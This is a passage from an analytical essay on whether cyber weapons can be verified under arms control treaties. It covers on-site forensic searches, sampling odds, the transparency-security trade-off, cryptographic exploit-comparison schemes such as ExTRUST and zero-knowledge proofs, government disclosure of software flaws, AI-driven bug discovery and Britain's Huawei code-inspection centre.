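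**Searching the storage.** Rowe and colleagues assume that no state would let a potential adversary carry material out of a secret facility, so inspectors would have to search on site with automated tools. They would start each computer from their own disc, which would carry the search programs. They would connect drives through write-blockers, which allow reading but prevent any change, so that nobody could accuse them of planting a weapon. The host would have to supply passwords and decryption keys, perhaps by lodging copies with a third party beforehand. Inspectors could compare what they find with known malware, much as a laboratory compares a chemical sample with known agents, but a new exploit has no reference sample.

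**Watching the networks.** Rowe and colleagues would place passive sensors where traffic enters each of a country's important networks. Their theory is that attack tools are unreliable and need testing on real targets, so a state will give itself away before a serious attack. Criminals mostly attack whoever is vulnerable, whereas a state's tests should cluster around its political opponents. One measure they suggest is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the observed pattern of attacks with the expected one:

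D = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x) / q(x))

Here q(x) is the share of malicious traffic that target x usually receives, and p(x) is the share it receives now. Suppose four countries usually receive a quarter each. If one of them suddenly receives 70% and the others 10% each, D rises from zero to about 0.64. That would be a useful warning, but only of tools being used. A state that stores its exploits and tests them on its own equipment produces no such traffic, though Rowe and colleagues argue that secret tests predict real performance badly.

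A rival could also watch without permission. Spy satellites can photograph a missile silo without touching it, but looking inside a government network usually means breaking into it, and the government may mistake the break-in for the start of an attack.

**Challenge visits.** Some treaties let one party demand an inspection of a site that another party never declared. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host can take up to 108 hours (four and a half days) after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them inside the perimeter. No one could dismantle a nerve agent plant and remove every chemical trace in that time, but wiping a server or taking its disks elsewhere takes only an afternoon. A cyber treaty would therefore need visits at almost no notice. In the convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection even on its more lenient terms.

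### Clues on a hard drive

Only the forensic part of this scheme has been tried on real data. Rowe and colleagues list things that an attack team's computers might contain, such as code from known attacks, stolen source code, tools for controlling other people's machines, and detailed maps of an adversary's networks. They also expect an unusual variety of techniques, because a team whose exploits often fail needs backups. Rowe (2012) describes signs of concealment that a program can find in a drive's directory, which lists the names, sizes and dates of its files. The directory is typically a thousand times smaller than the drive's contents, so checking it is fast.

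Nearly every clue has an innocent explanation. Rowe mentions some of those in the table, and others come from ordinary office and software work.

| Clue | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted files | Someone is hiding tools or plans | A company is protecting customer records |
| Code that is deliberately hard to read | The author wants to evade scanners | A software maker wants to prevent copying |
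| Fuzzers and remote-control programs | A team is finding flaws and taking over machines | Programmers are testing their own product, and IT staff are managing office computers |
| Metasploit, or code from old attacks | A team is collecting parts to reuse | Defenders are testing their own network |
| Maps of foreign networks | A team is choosing targets | Researchers are surveying the internet |
| Double file extensions, such as "setup.exe.txt" | Someone has disguised a program | Shortcuts, backups and compressed files often have them |
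| A familiar file under an unfamiliar name | Someone has disguised a file | Someone renamed a copy |
| Many deletions on one day | Someone destroyed evidence | Someone removed a large program |
| Known malware | The owner develops or spreads it | The computer caught a virus |

Commercial software and games often contain deliberately unreadable code, so Rowe and colleagues go too far in claiming that it has little legitimate use. The last row is also a problem in practice. An antivirus program found 6,874 files that matched virus signatures on just 48 of the drives Rowe studied, and their presence was largely unrelated to the other signs of suspicion.

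The drives came from a collection that researchers built by buying used equipment around the world. By March 2012 it held 2,310 drive images from 22 countries, containing 40 million files. Most of the drives came from desktops and laptops, and the great majority seemed to have had ordinary owners. To discard files of no interest, Rowe first removed the 30% whose hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, matched an entry in a US government library of published software. Further filtering raised the share removed to a third. Rowe then combined 15 measures, including odd file names, encrypted files and bursts of deletion, into one suspicion score for each of 837 Windows drives.

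The team also added a few drives on which people had deliberately behaved suspiciously, in effect a small positive control. The average score across all drives was 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The test drive with repeated deletions scored 0.54, the one with many encrypted messages scored 0.51, and three that simulated subtler malicious activity scored 0.53, 0.55 and 0.56.

All five score slightly above average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a third of the drives score 0.51 or more, so an inspector who wanted to catch all five would have to flag nearly 300 of the 837. Rowe reports that the drives above 0.6 all had intriguing features and deserved further study, but a threshold of 0.6 would have missed all five test drives.

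This makes the score a reasonable way to decide which drives to examine first, as Rowe intended, but a poor basis for clearing anyone. None of the test drives is described as belonging to a team that built exploits, so the experiment does not give a detection rate for such a team. Rowe also had in mind drives captured in surprise raids, whose owners had no time to hide much, whereas a state that has signed a treaty knows that inspectors are coming and has time to hide evidence.

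### How many computers to check

Suppose a state has 100,000 government computers and keeps attack tools on five of them. Inspectors check 1,000 at random and recognise the tools whenever they see them. Each of the five computers has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all five are left out is about 0.99⁵, or 95%. The inspectors would therefore find any tools only about 5% of the time.

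More generally, if inspectors check a fraction *f* of the computers and *k* of them hold tools, then approximately

P(at least one found) = 1 − (1 − f)^k

| Computers checked, of 100,000 | Tools on 1 computer | Tools on 5 | Tools on 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 5% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 41% | 99% |
| 45,000 | 45% | 95% | over 99.9% |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five, inspectors would have to check about 45,000 computers. If each took an hour, 100 inspectors working eight hours a day would need 56 working days, and the host could move the tools in the meantime. If inspectors checked only 1,000 computers and found nothing, the formula for a clean search given earlier shows that the probability that the state has no tools would rise only from 50% to 51%.

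Real inspectors would narrow the search first. If they knew that all five computers were in a building with 2,000 machines, checking 1,000 of those would give them a 97% chance of finding at least one of the five. But narrowing the search requires intelligence about where to look, and a host that expects inspectors to visit its cyber command can keep the tools somewhere else, such as the agriculture ministry.

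The calculation also assumes that inspectors always recognise the tool when they see it. If all five computers hold the same tool and inspectors have an 80% chance of recognising it, their chance of detecting it can't exceed 80%, even if they check every government computer.

An inspection of those 100,000 computers would miss any copies a state keeps elsewhere, such as with a contractor, on a rented server abroad or on a memory card in a drawer. Burgers and Robinson (2018) note in *Keep Dreaming* that small private companies, mostly with fewer than a dozen people, already make attack tools and sell them to governments. They also recall that US attempts to restrict the export of strong encryption in the 1990s went badly. Opponents printed the code in a book and on T-shirts and took it through customs. Much of what exploit writers know is in their heads, where no search of storage will find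 it.

### What an inspection gives away

Governments could object even to a perfect search, because inspecting a cyber weapon can destroy it. Counting a missile leaves it as dangerous as before. But inspecting a cyber weapon, Roguski explains, requires looking at its code, and a state that has seen the code can patch its own systems and update its scanners to detect the tool. This applies to the payload as well as the exploit. If a treaty let a state keep ten exploits, the state would lose all ten by proving that it had no more. An inspector with a search disc sees everything, though cryptographic methods might let two states compare exploits without showing them to each other.

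Roguski concludes that inspectors would need access to the entire government network, because code is easy to copy and move, and that no state would accept this. Borghard and Lonergan add that such access would show outsiders where the network is vulnerable. The inspectors' own governments could use that knowledge to break in later.

Many of the tools belong to police and intelligence agencies that have no intention of giving them up. Roguski reports that even states with a policy of disclosing the flaws they find disclose only around 90% and presumably keep the rest. The figure comes from the head of US Cyber Command in 2016. A White House cybersecurity coordinator said in 2017 that calls to disclose everything immediately were "tantamount to unilateral disarmament". The United States has an internal procedure for deciding which flaws to disclose, but according to Burgers and Robinson, leaks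 in 2017 showed agencies overriding or ignoring it. Schulze (2020), in *The State of Cyber Arms Control*, finds problems with verification in proposals modelled on older treaties, and considers an international version of the US procedure as a way forward.

Finally, governments are reluctant to limit their cyber weapons because they do not know what they would be giving up. To accept a limit on weapons, a state needs some idea of how strong it is compared with its rivals and what the weapons can do. Borghard and Lonergan argue that a state cannot judge either with much confidence in cyberspace. Nuclear technology changed slowly enough for governments to adjust their agreements, but a new cyber attack technique can appear without warning. Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach?* (2024) reports that countries are only now discovering the strategic value of cyber tools.

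Experts raise the same objections when researchers interview them. *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control* (Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter, 2023) combines a literature review with expert interviews, in which some questions compared cyber weapons with chemical ones. A summary by ESMT Berlin (2024), the business school where Pleil works, lists rapid technological change, a lack of political will, the absence of agreed definitions and the dual use of the tools among the main obstacles. Pleil told Computer Weekly that the experts "do not see any chance for verification mechanisms", especially because the inspections would have to be so intrusive. The interviews are good evidence of what specialists believe but weaker evidence that verification is impossible, since the specialists have presumably read the same literature as everyone else and none of them has seen a cyber inspection succeed or fail.

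### The trade-off between transparency and security

States feared exposing too much long before computers existed. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this fear is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack using what it has learned. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

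In their model, one state may secretly arm and another watches it. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the first state will keep to a deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] S ≥ λG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. Arming succeeds in a given period with probability λ, brings a gain G, and costs k. The left side is the expected punishment. S is the most the other state can offer for compliance. A state that cheats loses S if its arming succeeds and becomes known, or if monitoring detects the attempt first, which happens with probability τ.

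This is harder for weapons that are quick and cheap to make, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let S be 2 and G be 10. If arming costs 0.4 and has a 10% chance of success per period, monitoring has to detect at least 22% of attempts. If the cost falls to 0.1 and the chance of success rises to 20%, with everything else unchanged, it has to detect at least 94%. A deal is possible only if the necessary level of monitoring is below the maximum that the inspected state can safely allow.

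The model's assumption that everyone learns at once when a state has armed itself may make it too favorable to cyber treaties. A state can keep a newly finished zero-day exploit secret for years.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on several historical cases, including Iraq, which obstructed inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War even though it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but a visit would also reveal how his guards protected him. The office that concealed the weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials thought he resisted inspections because he was hiding weapons, when he was protecting the secrecy of his security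 arrangements.

A government that refuses to open its networks might be hiding exploits, or it might be protecting its diplomats' messages, its tax records and the names of its spies. Nearly every government would refuse, so refusal is weak evidence of cheating.

The trade-off is sometimes mild. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited large warships without any inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies and journalists could see them under construction. In the 1980s the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty instead allowed continuous monitoring of a missile factory with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles. Nobody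 knows what an equivalent sensor for cyber weapons would measure, because cyber weapons do not have to leave through a factory gate and have no physical feature that identifies them.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why some technologies are much harder to inspect than others. The difficulty depends on how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and on how widely the technology is used throughout the armed forces and the economy. The more widely it is used, the more an inspector would see besides the technology itself. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But the technology is confined to a few places, so a state can open its enrichment plant without exposing its army. Chemical weapons are also confined to a few places within the military, but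 the chemical industry is widespread, and companies pressed for inspection rules that would protect their trade secrets.

Cyber weapons are hard to classify and are mixed in with other technology. Vaynman and Volpe place them in a "dead zone" for arms control, along with drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and modern space technology. In their survey of 24 technologies, the only arms control agreement in this zone was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had major verification problems. Five cases is a small sample, and governments' reluctance to limit motor vehicles probably has little to do with inspections. The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons are a closer comparison to cyber weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban because ordinary spacecraft could also serve as weapons, and that inspecting them would disclose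 too much.

In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible, and that states which expected deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. The technical difficulty would remain, because a new leader who wanted such an agreement would still have to identify something that inspectors could examine.

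### What Russia, China and the United States want

The three largest cyber powers disagree about whether there should be a treaty. Russia has raised the subject at the United Nations since 1998 and favours binding rules. In 2009 it proposed a ban on the use of cyber weapons, which the United States rejected. In 2011 Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan submitted a draft code of conduct under which states would pledge not to spread "information weapons". The code was voluntary and included no inspections.

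China has supported Russia's proposals but particularly emphasises each state's sovereignty over its own part of the internet. It has also been wary of spelling out how the laws of war apply to cyberspace, arguing that this could legitimise cyber warfare. Western governments also objected that the 2011 draft asked states to cooperate in curbing information that undermined other countries' political and social stability, which could include criticism of a government.

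The United States prefers to apply existing international law and voluntary rules for state behavior. Its officials have cited verification as a reason to avoid limits on the weapons themselves. That reason is sound but also convenient, and supporters of a treaty suspect that the United States simply wants to keep its technical lead. Russia and China invite similar doubts, since Burgers and Robinson observe that both were conducting offensive operations while they called for a treaty. A state that expects to cheat loses little by proposing a ban without inspections. Insisting on inspections that nobody will accept is similarly safe for a state that is ahead. These states' public positions are therefore poor evidence of what any of them would agree to if verification worked.

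### Whether cyber arms control is possible

Burgers and Robinson think the project is hopeless. They argue that no country would restrict its cyber industry alone, because it would have to pay for enforcement and its experts would move abroad. An agreement among many countries would fail because any of them could cheat, and the others could not reliably trace an attack to its source. Like the critics of the Wassenaar rules, they expect controls to hinder defenders. They add that even a security update helps attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. To stop attack tools from spreading, they argue, governments would have to censor information about flaws.

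Supporters of a binding convention reply that other treaties have coped with dual-use technology and rapid change. Many ingredients of chemical weapons have peaceful uses, and the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can update its lists as the industry changes. Supporters want a cyber treaty to prohibit certain attacks, such as those on civilian targets, rather than the possession of tools. An international body would investigate attacks on behalf of all members to find out who had broken the rules. The model is the nuclear test ban treaty's planned network of 337 monitoring facilities, which gives every member access to data that most could not collect alone. Members would also receive technical help and assistance after an attack, which would give states a reason to join.

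Burgers and Robinson overstate the problem of tracing attacks. They write that accurate attribution "is not currently possible", but one of their own examples suggests otherwise. In 1998 American officials suspected Iraq of breaking into government computers. The mistake lasted for days and could have been dangerous, but investigators did find the culprits, four teenagers (two American, one Canadian and one Israeli). Governments have since publicly blamed particular states for major attacks, including NotPetya. Attribution is slow and open to dispute, which is a serious problem for a government deciding within hours whether to retaliate, but a smaller one for a treaty body that can take months.

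Coe and Vaynman show that a deal doesn't require perfect monitoring, only enough to make cheating not worth the risk. To rule out a deal because states could cheat, Burgers and Robinson would need to show that the chance of being caught is too low to deter them. That chance seems too low for possession of tools, based on the sampling figures, but Burgers and Robinson have not shown that it is too low for large attacks, which the victim usually notices.

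The supporters' comparison with chemical and biological weapons is weaker than it looks. Chemical weapons are useful in war only in bulk, they leave residues, and inspectors can examine a chemical plant without reading a government's email. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. That precedent shows that states will sign a ban they cannot verify, but it gives no reason to expect them to obey it.

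A ban on certain attacks would also place no limits on arsenals. The proposed investigators could identify who had carried out an attack, but not whether a state that had never attacked anyone had the capability to do so. The rules would mostly not cover spying, which uses many of the same exploits.

The two sides hardly disagree about the possession of tools. Supporters of a convention concede that monitoring possession would be close to impossible, and they design their treaty around this. Pleil reaches the same conclusion from the interviews and recommends banning actions instead of technologies. The two sides mainly disagree about whether rules on conduct would restrain anyone. No serious proposal from either side would let inspectors certify that a state has no offensive cyber capability.

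## Comparing stocks of exploits without revealing them

An exploit loses much of its value once a rival has seen it, which is one reason governments refuse inspections. With cryptography, two states can find out which exploits they both have while keeping the rest secret, and a state can prove that it has a working exploit without showing it to anyone. Neither method can show that a state has no exploits.

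*EXTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system for finding the exploits that states have in common. A state that keeps a software flaw secret leaves its own computers exposed to it. If a rival also knows the flaw, the danger is greater and the exploit is less likely to work, so the state loses less by reporting the flaw to the software's maker. States might therefore agree to give up the exploits they have in common, if they could identify them.

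### Computing with secret numbers

ExTRUST uses secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result from their private data without showing the data to each other or to a referee. Suppose states A, B and C have 12, 30 and 8 exploits, and want to know the total without any of them revealing its own number.

Each state splits its number into three shares. It picks two at random and chooses the third so that the last two digits of the sum of all three equal its number. If A's number is 12, its shares might be 25, 61 and 26, which add up to 112. Each state keeps one share and sends one to each of the others, then adds up the shares it holds and announces the last two digits of the total.

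| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A (12) | 25 | 61 | 26 |
| From B (30) | 70 | 14 | 46 |
| From C (8) | 9 | 55 | 44 |
| Announced | 4 | 30 | 16 |

The announced numbers add up to 50, the correct total. The only share of A's number that B has seen is 61, and that share was equally likely whatever A's number was. Multi-party computation hides everything except what participants can infer from the result, so B and C could still work out A's number together by subtracting their own numbers from the total.

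Comparing lists takes more than addition. Computers build every operation from logic gates that act on bits, each of which is 0 or 1. An XOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs differ, and an AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Two numbers are equal if all their corresponding bits match, which a circuit of XOR and AND gates can test. In the protocol that ExTRUST uses, the parties can compute XOR gates on hidden bits without communicating, but they must exchange messages for every AND gate, so the number of AND gates largely determines how long a comparison takes.

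### ExTRUST step by step

1. Each state describes each of its flaws by three things: the class of weakness, the affected platform (both taken from public catalogues) and the name of the faulty function in the program. A flaw that affects several platforms gets several entries.
2. The state converts each description into a hash of 256 bits. Two states that write the same description get the same hash.
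3. A preliminary secret computation finds the length of the longest list. States with shorter lists fill the gaps with random dummy entries.
4. Each state attaches two random keys to every entry. One will mean "nobody else has this" and the other "somebody else has this".
5. Each state sorts its list by hash. The joint circuit merges the hidden lists into one sorted list, which puts identical entries next to each other.
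6. The circuit compares neighbouring entries. It selects the "somebody else" key for entries that match and the "nobody else" key for the others.
7. The circuit shuffles the selected keys and shows them to everyone. Only the state that chose a key knows what it means.

Suppose A has five flaws with the hashes 12, 27, 41, 58 and 90, and B has five with the hashes 19, 27, 33, 58 and 76. (Real hashes have up to 78 digits.) The merged list is 12, 19, **27, 27**, 33, 41, **58, 58**, 76, 90. A sees its "somebody else" keys for 27 and 58 and its "nobody else" keys for 12, 41 and 90. All A learns about B's other three flaws is that A does not have them. A knows that "somebody else" is B because there are only two states, but in a larger group it would not know which state shared the flaw.

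The states must decide what to do after a match. If A and B report both shared flaws and the makers patch them, each state has three exploits left, and six of the original eight flaws remain secret. A state could instead use a matched exploit before the other side reports it, so an agreement would need a short deadline for disclosure. Reinhold and colleagues also describe variants that flag a flaw only if at least three states have it, or only if particular states do, such as the United States and China.

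They estimated the running time by timing a random circuit with the same number of AND gates on five servers over a simulated long-distance network. For five states with up to 500 entries each, the circuit had about 48 million AND gates.

| Entries per state | 2 states | 5 states | 10 states | 15 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 min | 14 min | 62 min | 146 min |
| 500 | 4 min | 31 min | 134 min | 314 min |
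| 1,000 | 7 min | 49 min | 210 min | 492 min |

These times are short enough for governments to run the comparison daily or weekly. In larger groups, a few servers could run it for all the members, provided their operators did not collude.

### Cheating and missed matches

An earlier prototype stored the hashes on a blockchain, a shared record that nobody can secretly alter. Each state had its own copy, so it could guess descriptions, hash them and look for matches without anyone noticing. Reinhold and colleagues estimate that there are about 2⁸¹ possible descriptions, but that figure counts every possible function name of up to three English words. An attacker who has the software can often list its actual functions. A program with 50,000 functions and about 500 possible classes of weakness gives only 25 million descriptions, which a laptop could hash in about a minute.

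The multi-party version prevents this attack because no state receives the others' hashes. It also stops a state from submitting a copy of a rival's entry as its own. The inputs stay secret even if all but one of the participants try to cheat. But states lose the ability to check for matches on their own at any time, which was one of the original requirements.

A state can still enter guesses as its own flaws, and a match would confirm that a rival has an exploit for that flaw. Reinhold and colleagues raise this problem for the blockchain prototype but treat the multi-party version as fully confidential. The result of the confidential computation still reveals the match, just as the total revealed A's number in the earlier example. Capping the length of the lists would limit such guessing. False entries could also trick a rival into disclosing an exploit that nobody else has.

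Honest states may miss matches too. Two experts might assign the same flaw to different classes of weakness or trace it to different functions. Someone who finds a flaw in a compiled program without the source code may not know the function's original name. Reinhold and colleagues would rather miss matches than report false ones, because states would soon abandon a system that made them give up unique exploits. They leave testing whether experts independently write the same description to future work, so nobody knows what share of real matches ExTRUST would find.

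### Proving that an exploit exists

States could prevent guessing by requiring a zero-knowledge proof that every entry is real. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours. Ben hides the balls behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ana then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced, but he still does not know what colour either ball is.

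To prove an exploit this way, both sides first agree on the exact program and on what counts as breaking it, such as writing outside the memory that the program has reserved. A tool turns the program and this definition into a circuit that follows the program step by step and outputs "true" only if the input breaks it. The prover supplies the exploit as a secret input and proves that the circuit outputs "true".

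The circuits can become enormous. Trail of Bits' *Reinventing Vulnerability Disclosure using Zero-knowledge Proofs* calculates that a simple design needs a circuit of at least 5 GB to check 100 instructions on a machine with 50 MB of memory, because it models the whole memory at every step. Checking the memory separately removes most of this bulk. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) uses this and other shortcuts to prove the existence of three real flaws in older versions of widely used software. One was Heartbleed, which let attackers read private data from servers that used the encryption library OpenSSL. The verifier learns which program is vulnerable and what type of flaw it has, but not how to trigger it. That would still reveal too much for ExTRUST, since a state that proved its entries this way would tell its rivals which programs it can attack.

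Google used a zero-knowledge proof for a related purpose in March 2026. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) announced that Google had found a method that would let future quantum computers use fewer resources to break the cryptography that protects many cryptocurrencies. After consulting the US government, Google published a proof that the method existed without revealing it.

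Within weeks, Trail of Bits forged a proof of an even better method by exploiting bugs in Google's checking program (*We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, 2026). Google has fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims still stand. But states that relied on such proofs would have to trust the checking software as well as the mathematics.

The secret did not last long either. About two months after Google's announcement, the French researcher André Schrottenloher published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), which showed how to build circuits with similar costs. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), Gidney, who found Google's original improvement, admits that the team's earlier papers had given away the main ideas. Gidney adds that a proof draws attention to a problem, and that other researchers then know a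 solution exists, while criminals and spies know whom to target for it. If a state proved it could break into a particular phone, its rivals would likewise know where to look for the flaw.

### Why no such proof shows that a state has none

Google's statement in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) begins "We possess". A prover has to supply only one working example to prove possession. To prove that it has no exploits, a state would have to supply everything it possesses, and the verifier can't know whether the state has left anything out. A state could prove that no file on a certain disk is a known exploit, but it could keep its exploits on another disk.

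ExTRUST has the same limitation. A state with 100 exploits can enter only dummies and get the same result as a state with none. ExTRUST has no chance of detecting a deliberate omission, so by the formula for a clean search, an empty result is no evidence that the state lacks exploits.

*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a proof of absence. It presents a method for proving that a secret program meets a public specification. A company might use something like it to prove that its product never performs some forbidden action, without revealing the code. But the proof applies only to the program the company submits, and the company may have others.

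Proving that the target software lacks a type of flaw works better than comparing stocks of exploits. If a mathematical proof shows that a program has no memory errors, then nobody has an exploit that depends on one. The proof rules out such exploits for every state at once, but it covers only one type of flaw in one program.

### Why warheads are easier

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a scheme that uses cryptographic commitments to track secret stocks of nuclear warheads. A state combines a record with a random number, hashes the result and gives the hash to the other side. The hash does not reveal the record, but the state cannot swap the record for a different one later.

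Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of such commitments. Whenever the warhead moves or its status changes, the state adds a new commitment and a zero-knowledge proof that the change follows the treaty's rules, for instance that the warhead has not gone to an undeclared site. From time to time, the other side challenges the state to open some of the earlier commitments. The links between commitments prevent the state from rewriting a warhead's history to suit the challenge.

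The cryptography cannot show that the original list was complete. For that, Perry relies on the databases that the United States and Russia already use to manage their warheads. Both countries have strong reasons to keep these accurate, since a false record could lead to a lost or stolen weapon, and satellites or intercepted signals could expose a discrepancy. A warhead is also in only one place at a time and needs guards and maintenance, so a hidden stock would require hidden bases and staff, whereas an exploit left off the list could be stored on a memory card.

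Anthropic (2026) already publishes a ledger of commitments to software flaws. It contains hashes of flaws that Anthropic's models have found and that the company has reported or plans to report, so that outsiders can later check the details against the hashes. On 2 November 2026, the ledger had 7,349 entries, while Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for 629. When the ledger first appeared, the security company VulnCheck noticed that a flaw was missing, which it could do only because Anthropic had already announced the flaw. The ledger included it by November.

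States could use commitments in the same way to catch some cheating after the fact. If investigators traced an attack to a state that had promised to list all its exploits, they could check whether the exploit used was on its list. This check would miss any unlisted exploit the state never used.

### What governments reveal about their stocks

The United States reveals more than most governments, but not the size of its stock. In the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, representatives of several agencies decide whether to report a newly found flaw to the software's maker or keep it for spying, police work or attacks. US law requires the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to report on the process every year. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports 39 flaws disclosed in the 2023 fiscal year, including 29 new submissions and ten from earlier years that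 officials had reconsidered. The agencies do not track how many of the disclosed flaws the makers patched.

The U.S. government's first specific figures on the flaws it discloses left out how many it had kept secret, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. Without that number, it is impossible to check the claim that the government discloses about 90% of the flaws it finds. If the 39 disclosures were 90% of the total, the agencies kept about four. But a percentage gives a minor bug the same weight as a way into every iPhone, so the flaws they kept could be the most dangerous ones.

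### How long exploits last

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examines 207 exploits from one private group, dating from 2002 to 2016. On average, 6.9 years passed between the private discovery of a flaw and its public disclosure. The Intercept (2017) reports that about a quarter of the exploits lasted a decade or more and another quarter lasted less than 18 months.

With exploits lasting 6.9 years on average, a state that kept only four new ones a year would eventually have about 28 at any one time.

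Outsiders independently found about 5.7% of the flaws each year. If that rate stayed constant, a flaw would have about a one in three chance of being rediscovered over 6.9 years. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr and Ablon, 2017) warns that the estimate depends heavily on the time interval. The estimate also compares a private collection with public discoveries, not one secret stock with another. If two states' stocks overlapped this little, ExTRUST would remove only a small part of them, and my example of two shared flaws out of five would greatly overstate the overlap. The overlap may be larger where states search the same few popular products.

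Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observes that if exploits last long enough and others rarely find the same flaws, even an honest review would seldom vote to disclose them. This is hard to reconcile with the 90% claim, unless most of the disclosed flaws were little use to the agencies.

### When AI can refill the stock

The data behind these estimates end in 2016, and AI models now find flaws much faster. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* reports that in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft's engineers expected adversaries to find the same bugs as soon as they had similar models.

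Faster discovery could shorten the life of existing exploits, and Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, raises the possibility that it will leave governments with fewer usable flaws. The Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching* stresses instead that AI will make zero-days cheaper and quicker to replace. So far, attackers do not seem to be running out of exploits. Google researchers counted an average of 11 exploited zero-days a month in 2026, up from eight in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). These figures cover only detected attacks, and include those by criminals and spyware companies as well as states.

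Both effects make a count of exploits less informative. A state that wanted to keep 28 exploits with an average life of six months would need to find 56 a year instead of four. That would once have taken a large team, but it looks modest compared with 231 serious bugs in one product in one month, even if only a fraction of them lead to working exploits. A state could then truthfully declare that it has no exploits and have new ones within days. To judge its capability, inspectors would need to know which models it can use, how much computing power it has, and how quickly its staff can turn a flaw into a reliable exploit.

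Daniel (2026) argues in *After the Flood* that the US must change its process for retaining flaws because AI will discover so many more of them. A review in which officials debate each flaw suits a few dozen cases a year, not thousands.

Private comparison may become more useful, because states that search the same software with similar models will probably find more flaws in common. AI companies could use it as well. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they were withholding their methods. They did not say in their statement whether they had found the same weaknesses. A private comparison could determine this without either company showing its work to the other. However, ExTRUST would need a new way to describe the entries, because a weakness in the underlying mathematics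 cannot be identified by naming a faulty function.

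## Inspecting a company's code

Governments refuse to let foreign inspectors read their code, but a company may allow it in order to sell abroad. Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, did so in Britain. In November 2010 it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where security researchers searched its products for flaws.

The British government wanted to know whether Huawei's equipment in Britain's telephone networks had weaknesses that somebody could use to spy on traffic or shut a network down. This was a narrower question than whether Huawei had any offensive cyber capability, and nobody was trying to show that it had none.

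### Who ran the Huawei centre

Huawei owned the centre and employed its staff. In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected to this "self-policing arrangement", as Information Age reported in *MPs unconvinced by Huawei's cyber security unit, "the Cell"*. The committee wanted the staff to come from GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency.

In the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), National Security Adviser Kim Darroch recommended that the centre's staff remain Huawei employees. He reasoned that outsiders would have less access because Huawei had signed non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers. GCHQ would instead lead the appointment of senior staff and chair a new oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair.

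The staff had to pass the same vetting as intelligence officers. Three recruits failed it in 2017 after being hired, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018*. The accountancy firm Ernst & Young checked every year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre, but did not judge the technical work. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) reported that by the end of 2018 the centre had 38 staff and a new building that Huawei had approved to hold all its source code.

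The inspectors still depended on Huawei for everything they examined. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* records that in 2020 Huawei was late delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware they requested. The board found that the delays had done no harm. It was more concerned about a contractual matter that had in practice limited the government's freedom to choose which products the centre analysed.

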